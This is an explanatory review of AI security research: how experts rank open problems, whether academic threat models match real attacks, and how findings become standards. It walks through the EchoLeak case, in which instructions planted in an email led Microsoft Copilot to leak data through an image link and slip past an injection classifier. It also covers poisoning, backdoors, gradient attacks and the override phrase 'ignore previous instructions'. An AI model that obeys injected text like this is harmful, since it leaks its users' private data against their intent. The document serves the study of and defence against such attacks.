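# Human and organisational gaps in AI security research, and how findings become standards

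## What makes an AI security problem socio-technical?

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the systems around them, from people who try to manipulate, steal or sabotage them. The field grew out of research on machine learning models, and much of its literature is still about models. In *AI Security Map*, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing surveys and found that most classify attacks and defences without following an attack through to the people it harms. Yet an attack on a working system also depends on the product that contains the model, the access an organisation has given it, and the habits of the people who use it. A problem is socio-technical when it depends on people, organisations and technology together, so that nobody can analyse any one of them alone.

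### The EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. They called it EchoLeak. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, files and chat history, and passes what it finds to a language model with the question. The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the search picked up the email along with internal documents. The model then followed instructions in the email to take the most sensitive information it had been given and write it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

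Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no affected customers. The details came out on 11 June. The Spanish cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its register entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later reconstructed the case from public accounts, without reproducing the attack.

Part of the failure lay in the model. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, calls the resulting risk inherent in how current models work. The company had put a classifier in front of the model to screen incoming text for hidden instructions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the discoverers got past it by wording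 the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

Other parts lay in the product's design. Copilot mixed outside mail with internal documents in a single request to the model. The filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers missed an alternative way of writing a link. The page loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. These last two are ordinary software faults, and an engineer could repair the link filter without knowing anything about the customer.

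How much data an attacker can steal through Microsoft Copilot depends on the victim's access permissions. According to Microsoft's product documentation, Copilot runs with the access rights of the person using it, so an attack on a finance director would reach whatever the finance director can open. That depends on how freely the organisation has shared its files over the years, which no model developer controls.

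The discoverers have published conflicting accounts of whether customers could have prevented the attack through their settings. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented it. In Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, the same team attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and says customers can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Ravia's account looks more accurate for the months before the fix. Customers got a dedicated setting for keeping external email out of Copilot only in June 2026, as a preview, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) ("DLP" is data loss prevention). However, Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the 2025 patches added some options for restricting outside messages, and the team may mean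 those in its question-and-answer page.

EchoLeak followed a pattern that Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had already seen in a dozen products. The pattern can appear wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and some way of sending data out. Microsoft closed EchoLeak without customers having to do anything, and that particular chain of faults can fairly be called a bug. But a related flaw turned up in Copilot's enterprise search a year later. The Next Web reports that with SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026, one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have let an attacker take emails, calendar entries and files. These products combine private data with outside text because customers want them to. People buy an assistant like Copilot to search their files and summarise their mail,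 and much of that mail comes from strangers.

The proposed remedies also depend on people. Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against six elements of the attack. They credit human review of external content with stopping five of the six, and no other defence with stopping more than three. They based these ratings on their own judgement, without running experiments, and assumed that the reviewer would notice something wrong. The employee in EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and the email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email as a source. Whether a person would catch such an attack depends on attention and working conditions, so researchers cannot find out by studying the model alone.

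### Coal mines and passwords

The practice of studying equipment and its users as one system comes from coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. British pits had brought in machinery that could work a long coal face in one go. Small groups of men who had handled the whole job were replaced by a large workforce in shifts. Each shift did a single task and depended on how well the previous shift had done its own. Trist and Bamforth found strain, absence and low output, which they attributed to the fit between the machinery and the way management had organised the work. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute came to call such a combination of machinery and work organisation a socio-technical system.

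Anne Adams and Angela Sasse made a similar argument about computer security in their 1999 paper *Users Are Not the Enemy*. They asked employees how they dealt with passwords. Many wrote them down or chose weak ones, which security departments tended to see as careless. Adams and Sasse found that employees had to remember more passwords, and change them more often, than they could manage while doing their jobs, and that security staff had told them little about the actual threats. Stricter rules made the behaviour worse. The lesson applies fairly directly to AI. People tend to bypass a safeguard that gets in the way of their work, and its designers have to count that as part of how well the safeguard performs.

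### AI security, AI safety and cybersecurity

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI safety from AI security, terms often used interchangeably, by what each protects. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, while security work protects the system itself against malicious outsiders. A fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses may be a tolerable safety risk, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can make it happen every time, so security researchers plan for the worst case.

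The boundary between AI safety and AI security is not sharp. A security failure can cause the same harm that safety work aims to prevent, and Qi and colleagues note that some researchers treat security as part of safety while others do the reverse. They worry that if lawmakers interpret "AI safety" narrowly, policy discussions may overlook attackers without anyone having decided to exclude them.

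AI security is closely related to ordinary cybersecurity. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. AI security differs from the rest of cybersecurity because it includes attacks that work only because a model learns its behaviour from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these attacks for NIST, the US standards institute. Four of them recur throughout the field.

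**Prompt injection** hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker can type the instructions directly or plant them in an email, web page or document that someone else's assistant will process later. EchoLeak used the second, indirect method.

In **data poisoning**, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Some poisoned models behave normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small white square in an image, and then produce the answer the attacker chose.

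In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters the input, without changing the model, so that the model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, slight changes to a stop sign lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

**Model theft** is copying a model that its owner keeps private. A thief may break in and take the weights, the numbers that training produced. A thief may also send the model many queries and work out its details from the answers, a method Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction.

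None of these attacks is a matter for engineers only. Developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoning after training, if at all. ETSI's standard addresses this partly through record-keeping. It requires developers to document where the data came from and how they obtained it, so that someone can trace the damage later. The NIST taxonomy warns that "system" may refer to the organisation and social setting around a model as well as to the software. EchoLeak centred on a new kind of attack on the model, but it also used older web security faults to get data out.

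### Three gaps

It helps to ask why a weakness persists. Sometimes nobody knows how to fix it, which is a knowledge gap, as with detecting indirect prompt injection. Classifiers catch some attacks and miss others, and in July 2025 Microsoft described detection with a guarantee as "still an open research challenge". Microsoft therefore designs its products assuming that some injections will get through, and tries to limit what they can do.

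A practice gap exists when a solution is known but organisations do not apply it. Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak would fail against an assistant designed never to use mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This design follows the old principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires. Copilot's setting for external email offers a coarse version of this principle, but it is off by default. In November 2026, Microsoft postponed the setting's general release from January 2027 to June 2027, two years after EchoLeak was disclosed.

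An administrator who leaves off the block on Copilot processing external email probably has reasons other than negligence. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) supports the block but describes its drawbacks. Much of what an organisation needs to know arrives by email from partners. The block covers old messages as well as new ones, so the same question can suddenly get a different answer. It also treats mail from a sister company as external if the two run separate Microsoft accounts, even if those accounts are formally linked. The article suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives, which requires someone to decide what different people in the organisation need.

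A standards gap exists where organisations already apply a measure but no standard requires it. Microsoft marks outside text before a model reads it, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This lowers the risk of indirect prompt injection but does not remove it. The introduction to ETSI's standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that make AI different, yet none of the standard's numbered clauses mentions the attack or calls for marking untrusted text. The closest clauses set general duties to withstand adversarial attacks and to check and clean inputs. There is a case for leaving the technique out, because a standard that prescribes one technique may be out of date within a year. However, a buyer cannot infer from a supplier's compliance that the supplier marks untrusted text.

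A knowledge gap calls for research, a standards gap calls for committee drafting, and a practice gap calls for changes to defaults, costs and incentives. More research on detection would not help a customer whose administrator has never heard of the email setting.

### Guidance, standards, law and the people they address

Three kinds of document cover what organisations should do about AI security, and they differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice, such as the NIST taxonomy, which NIST states is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. A standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out agreed requirements or guidance. It is also voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it binding. Regulation is law, such as the European Union's AI Act, and organisations within its scope must comply.

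In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation that ignores a "should" can still claim to meet the standard, but one that ignores a "shall" cannot. Under ETSI's standard, developers and system operators shall give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and should build in ways for people to oversee it. Under one provision, a company that works with an outside provider shall investigate that provider and should ensure that the provider follows the standard.

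The same standard divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five roles. The right-hand column below is one reading of how the roles apply to EchoLeak.

| Role | Who holds it | In the EchoLeak case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system | Microsoft, and OpenAI as maker of the underlying model |
| System operator | Whoever embeds, deploys or maintains the system in an organisation | The customer's IT department |
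| Data custodian | Whoever controls data permissions and the integrity of the data, or sets policy for its use | Whoever decides which staff can open which files |
| End-user | An employee or consumer who uses the system | The employee who asked Copilot a question |
| Affected entity | People, and other technologies, that the system affects without their necessarily using it | A client whose details were in the files |

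ETSI presumably uses "affected entities" to mean people whom AI systems affect indirectly, since its definition adds that they do not necessarily interact with the system. The literal wording, "not directly affected by AI systems", would include nearly everyone.

One organisation can hold several roles. A company that builds a model and deploys it in-house, for example, is both developer and system operator. Cloud products make the roles even harder to separate. Microsoft developed Copilot and also maintains it on its own servers, so it could repair EchoLeak without customers having to do anything. But it could not decide for those customers which of their employees should have had access to the files.

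## Which open problems do experts rank highest, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

AI security has no agreed list of open problems. Several groups drew up lists in 2025 and 2026, mostly to guide funders and governments, but they asked different people different questions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, came closest to ranking the whole field. Most of them work for RAND, an American research institute, or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They rank ten priority areas by importance and ten by cost-effectiveness, for a total of 18 because two areas appear on both lists.

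### How the experts scored the problems

The team interviewed five of the 30 experts it had invited and drew up a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. It then held a workshop for 14 people: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas, and the researchers merged duplicates. Before any discussion, each participant rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5, and could skip some. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for work already under way. In the end, 68 projects had scores.

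The published importance scores are not simple averages of the experts' marks. Gekker and colleagues first converted the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. They explain that this follows the wording of the scoring guide the experts used. They then applied a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

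The last term assumes that every project on a problem contributes equally. If three teams already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value.

Gekker and colleagues group the 18 areas under four themes. Sorting them instead by the kind of work they call for gives this picture:

| Kind | Priority area | Importance rank | Cost-effectiveness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Permission frameworks for AI agents (models that act through tools, such as sending email) | 3 | – |
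| Technical | Confidential computing (hardware that shields data and models during use) | 4 | – |
| Technical | AI that writes more secure code | 5 | – |
| Technical | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 8 | – |
| Technical | Formal verification (mathematical proof of security properties) | 9 | – |
| Technical | Threat modelling of AI that attacks the systems it runs on | – | 5 |
| Organisational | Information and incident sharing | 2 | 6 |
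| Organisational | Assessment and auditing of AI companies and systems | 7 | – |
| Organisational | Risk management framework for AI agents | 10 | 4 |
| Organisational | Online hub of security tools and guidance | – | 1 |
| Organisational | Specifications for top-tier red teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) | – | 2 |
| Organisational | Incident response playbooks | – | 3 |
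| Organisational | AI security standards | – | 7 |
| Organisational | Shared terminology | – | 9 |
| Governmental | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1 | – |
| Governmental | Public-private partnerships | 6 | – |
| Governmental | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society | – | 8 |
| Governmental | Government background checks for AI company staff | – | 10 |

Some areas could go elsewhere. Permission frameworks, for instance, need software to enforce them and people to decide what an agent may do.

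Technical areas fill half of the importance list, while organisational areas fill seven of the ten places on the cost-effectiveness list. Part of this contrast comes from the formula. The online hub has the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, although its importance score of 8.75 is the lowest of the 20 that Gekker and colleagues publish. Permission frameworks score 46.00 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. These scores imply a denominator of more than 1,300 for permission frameworks and about 4 for the hub. Gekker and colleagues do not publish the effort scores or the counts of existing projects, so a reader cannot tell whether permission frameworks are very hard, very crowded or both. Elsewhere they describe work on them as "relatively nascent", which does not suggest a crowded field.

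Gekker and colleagues combined three projects that the panel had scored separately into "information and incident sharing". Its second place for importance comes from one of them, in which governments pass threat intelligence to AI companies (46.75). A body for sharing information across industry and government scored 37.89. Protocols for sharing AI security incidents scored 32.50, the same as standards, and would not have made the importance list on their own.

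### How close the votes were

The published averages and standard deviations are precise enough to reconstruct the individual ratings. Only nine of the 14 participants can have rated the deterrence strategy. Four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. Twelve rated permission frameworks, with five 5s, five 4s and two 3s. On the original scale, permission frameworks average 4.25 and deterrence 4.00, so deterrence ranks higher only because the scores were converted. Confidential computing, fourth on the published list, averages 4.36 on the original scale, higher than both. All eleven people who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5.

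If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, it would have fallen from first place to sixth. Standards would have made the importance list if one expert who gave them a 4 had given them a 5. The conversion may well capture what the experts meant, if the guide described a 5 as far more important than a 4, but the order still depends on one or two people's scores. The importance list is more useful as a set of problems that most of the panel considered serious than as a ranking.

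### The panel and its interests

Gekker and colleagues describe their experts as global but do not give the workshop participants' nationalities. The governmental priorities are largely American. The deterrence strategy is for the United States, and the background checks would adapt American security clearances. A European or Asian panel would probably not have put an American deterrence strategy first. Gekker and colleagues recruited through professional networks, which they acknowledge may have biased the sample.

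Commercial interests are a more awkward problem. Irregular sells red teaming, model evaluation and auditing, and the paper recommends specifications for red teaming and protocols for auditing. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The disclosure describes the recommendations on agents as closely aligned with the company's product.

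RAND used peer review to address the conflicts of interest. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before starting. RAND asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This was a serious precaution, but the paper does not report what the reviewers concluded or what changed as a result. RAND also ran the review itself, even though its own staff had co-written the paper.

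There is little sign that the conflicts of interest shaped the top of either list, since Irregular sells neither a national deterrence strategy nor a free hub. They could have had more effect on the steps the researchers carried out themselves, which were merging the candidate projects and deciding which existing efforts were large enough to count. The second step matters a great deal because going from no existing projects to one halves a problem's cost-effectiveness. Publishing the counts would let outsiders check those decisions.

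### Where are the users?

None of the 18 areas is about the behaviour of the people who use AI systems, though some chapters touch on it. The chapter on permission frameworks warns that people who must approve many agent actions may tire and start approving everything. It proposes interfaces that help reviewers spot the riskiest part of a request, and a study of how organisations handle agent permissions now, including the workarounds they have found. That study would resemble Adams and Sasse's work on passwords. The chapter on background checks recommends training staff at AI companies to recognise attempts to manipulate them.

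The panel scored a project on governing how AI models interact with the outside world, not these individual ideas. Specialist authors worked out the details afterwards, so the third-place ranking of permission frameworks does not show that the experts consider tired reviewers an important problem.

A project on users may have been among the 48 whose scores Gekker and colleagues leave out, so the panel may have considered one and scored it low. But the panel was also unlikely to raise the subject, because the organisers chose people with experience in AI policy, national security, cybersecurity or AI development and did not look for specialists in how people behave at work. The paper also concentrates on the most capable AI systems and on attackers as strong as foreign governments. An office worker's habits with an AI assistant are a fairly distant concern for a company guarding model weights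 against a foreign intelligence service, but a closer one for most organisations that buy such an assistant.

### A survey that left people out on purpose

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) reached more people in *Expert Survey*, but with a narrower scope. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 replied. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two criteria: whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise".

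In O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, followed by testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three or four respondents rated each of these areas. The fourth-place result, for automated monitoring of AI agents, is better supported because nine respondents rated it and largely agreed. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that too few people had rated, including methods for auditing AI systems, which Gekker and colleagues' panel considered both important and cost-effective.

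The survey reveals little about human and organisational problems, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and socio-technical research. The nearest area, human-AI interaction and collaboration, came 57th of the 76 ranked. It covers the design of interfaces and the effect of AI on human decisions, and at most five people rated it. Defending against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) came 51st, based on four ratings. That is surprisingly low, given that EchoLeak used this kind of attack, but the survey closed in March 2025, three months before the details of EchoLeak came out. The survey also set a very high threshold for harm, and an attack that empties one company's mailboxes would rarely cause $10 billion in losses.

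Some security areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Access control scored 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on achievability, while securing the hardware and software supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues infer that such work needs larger, longer programmes. Their combined score moves these areas down the list, so a funder with more money or time should look at the two averages separately.

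### Singapore and Washington

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the outcome of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities. The document covers AI safety as a whole and groups priorities by subject instead of scoring them, so it does not rank one problem above another. However, it draws on a much wider range of countries than Gekker and colleagues' recommendations do.

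The Singapore document gives human and organisational matters more space. Its ten principles for managing AI agents include human oversight, the ability to interrupt an agent, and least privilege. Its priorities for agents in the economy include defences against prompt injection. It also calls for organisations to have clear processes for raising concerns and reporting incidents. Users appear in its priorities mainly as people whom AI might harm, for example by reinforcing damaging beliefs, rather than as people who affect a system's security.

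The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a two-day meeting on AI security in April 2026, at the request of the National Science Foundation. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) reports that speakers from companies including Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm discussed infrastructure, threat analysis, benchmarks and AI agents. The meeting was meant to inform an issue paper on research priorities, which had not appeared when the Academies updated D'Amico's article on 11 May. The plan for the paper, given in the Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, lists four possible subjects: the limits of conventional cybersecurity, new weaknesses and threats, new defences, and gaps in knowledge. The plan does not mention the behaviour of users and organisations, though this could come under any of the four.

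### Agreement on adoption and oversight

Among organisational problems, experts agree most clearly on the practice gap, where known defences go unused. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they ask for stronger incentives and accountability. Gekker and colleagues point to cost, integration and organisational capacity as barriers to adopting available fixes. O'Brien and colleagues could not have found this problem because they asked only about technical research.

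All three documents also prioritise oversight of AI agents, but they focus on different aspects of it. The survey's respondents favoured automated monitoring. Gekker and colleagues want to reduce the demands on human reviewers' attention, but they advise against relying on one agent to check another, since agents with similar training may miss the same problems. Casper and Mindermann warn that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

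This agreement gives some reason to trust the rankings, but the groups are not fully independent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and O'Brien and colleagues thank him for his advice. Someone from IAPS, which produced the survey, also contributed to the Singapore document.

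## Do the attacks that researchers study match those that organisations face?

Expert rankings show what specialists worry about, which may differ from what attackers do. Critics within the field argue that academic research on AI security assumes attackers with far more access than real ones have. For image classifiers, spam filters and similar systems, the evidence mostly supports them. Their criticism applies less to AI agents, because an attacker may need only an email address to attack one. It is harder to establish how many attackers try.

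### What a threat model assumes

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, and what they know and can do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) divide threat models into three parts. Knowledge is what the attacker can see, such as the training data, the model's weights or its answers. Capabilities are what the attacker can change, such as training examples or the inputs to a finished model. The goal may be to make the system useless, to cause particular wrong answers, or to extract something secret. Grosse and colleagues also want researchers to consider what an attack costs, since an attacker will go ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

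Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to block photographs of banned goods, and two sellers want to get a photograph past it. The first has somehow obtained a complete copy of the model. She can calculate the gradient, which shows, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's error. In the simplest version of the attack, she then shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

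altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

Here ε is small, perhaps two steps on a brightness scale of 256. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier may now get it wrong. Researchers call this a white-box attack.

The second seller has only an ordinary account. He crops the photograph, darkens it, adds a sticker, and uploads each version to see which listings stay up. He may wait hours for a result, and the marketplace may close his account after a few refusals. But he needs no mathematics, and his picture can look odd as long as buyers recognise the goods.

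Researchers also study black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model and learns from its outputs over many queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies reported fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. The same methods worked less well on live cloud services, which the paper attributes to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

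The labels "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead, so readers have to check what each paper assumes about the attacker. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found that the attacker had the training data in some "white-box" papers but not in others. In one "black-box" paper, the attacker had ready-made models for the same task as the target.

### The case against gradients

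Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and the Norton Research Group, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. A cybersecurity company also gave them data from a phishing detector in everyday use. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small part of the remainder and found tricks that had been around for decades.

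This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use more sophisticated ones. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as legitimate and never reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the attack that was more efficient by the usual academic measure, query count, probably took more working time.

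Real systems also have other defences in front of the model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, the first of which was meant to stop attacks at scale, such as floods of queries. Few messages reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful, and the sender got no immediate response to learn from. An attack that beats the last model in a laboratory may therefore never reach it in practice.

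Research at the time seldom reflected any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and classed 88 as work on attacking or defending machine learning. Of these 88, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system's model, and its operators do not give them a way to query it. The measurements the model uses also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust them as freely as the pixels in an image.

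### What access do outsiders have?

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models, of whom 201 answered every question. Each described one system and what people outside the company could see or submit. The team compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers.

Outsiders could submit inputs to the model in 34.6% of cases. In 4.1% of cases, they could also inspect the model, as a white-box attack requires. White-box attacks nevertheless make up 52% of the records in the dataset behind *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning.

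Research and practice also differed in the number of queries. The table compares how many queries the attacks in 11 papers on black-box evasion needed with how many the practitioners' systems allowed. About 19% of participants did not answer the question about queries.

| Queries from outsiders | Papers that needed this many | Systems that allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
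| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. On these figures, an attack would be possible against about 24% of the systems if it needs 1,000 queries, and against up to 44% if it needs only a handful. Reducing the number of queries needed would add to the systems that can be attacked, but existing attacks already have plenty of possible targets.

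Research on data poisoning was further from practice. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, even more. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could access their training data directly, but there are also indirect routes. Some companies that locked down their own data had taken most of it from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it earlier. And 48.1% of participants took a model from someone else and trained it further, so they could inherit a hidden backdoor even if nobody tampered with their data.

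Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in practice, though researchers often assumed the attacker had more advantages than is realistic. Their margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample, but they recruited volunteers through personal contacts, LinkedIn and Slack, mostly in Europe and North America. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures describe models that companies built or adapted themselves and cannot be applied to an assistant like Copilot.

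### The record of real attacks in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent attacks went through the ordinary software around the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP broke into several popular software projects in March 2026, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models from different companies. The group planted code that stole cloud keys and other credentials, then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from them. A month earlier, researchers had reported malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with wide access to its user's computer.

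Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no attacker make a breakthrough against the core security of the most advanced models. Google sells such models, so it has an interest in calling them resilient. But its incident response business, Mandiant, worked on many cases connected with TeamPCP, so Google's account of how the attackers got in comes from direct experience.

Prompt injection is common on the web, but most of it is crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. More than half were meant to disrupt any machine reading the page, for example by telling it to return random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyright.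 Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

In the main web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, site operators had placed four out of five prompt injections on their own sites. Many of these operators do not want AI companies to copy their pages. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to about 1% or less.

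In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search, which also found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business. Google saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base.

Both searches began with known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI. Neither search covered private email, where someone trying to steal company documents would be more likely to attack. The results are therefore a fair guide to careless injections on public pages, but not to careful ones.

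Some attackers do want money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One set of pages posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first pushed the pages up the search results so that agents would find them. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported that it had for the first time seen injected text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. This attack has the same purpose as a classic evasion attack, but it works by writing to the model in plain language.

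Public records contain much less about data poisoning and model theft. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey that found real cases of poisoning, but nobody has a reliable count. Poisoning is hard to trace, and theft can be hard to notice because the owner still has the original.

### Why the databases disagree with the experts

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a widely used list of security risks in software built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared a vote by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public records. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP project that produces the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote and 12th in the records, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. The two rankings agreed so weakly overall that chance could explain the agreement.

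Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. The choice of records may matter as much, because about 95% of them came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which mainly list flaws that a supplier can patch. Prompt injection exploits a general weakness of language models, so many cases may never get an entry. An entry also shows only that somebody found a flaw, as with EchoLeak.

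The databases are weakest on poisoning. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many poisoning cases the databases were missing, so they placed poisoning by the practitioners' vote alone. Specialist collections are too small to help. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten incident reports on the AI Vulnerability Database's website.

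### How agents changed the mismatch

Agents have narrowed the gap between the access that researchers assume and the access that real attackers have. A researcher who plants instructions in an email or web page assumes only the access that any stranger has. The attack requires some skill with words but no gradient calculations. Researchers have also begun to study whole systems, as Apruzzese and colleagues urged. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) collects 284 attacks on agents from the literature, which pass through memory, document search, tools and code execution as well as the model's instructions.

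In another respect the gap has widened, because researchers invent attacks on agents faster than criminals adopt them. Practitioners surveyed by Lambros and Wilson ranked poisoning an agent's long-term memory fourth and attacks on its tool connections seventh. Both came 16th in the public records, but with a range from 6th to 20th, so the records are weak evidence of where either belongs. The data-stealing prompts that Google looked for are a clearer case, because researchers had published them and attackers could have copied them.

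*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that research is thinnest where attacks would do the most harm. Its examples include long-term corruption of memory and secret cooperation between agents. Adding 22 papers from the previous year gave the survey only one more entry in this area. But "most harm" is the survey's own judgement of severity, and severe attacks are not necessarily likely.

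### Is it worth studying attacks nobody has seen?

Defenders of the research reply that published incidents are a fraction of real attacks. The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases. It held 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). A company that discovers a data theft the public hasn't noticed has little reason to report it.

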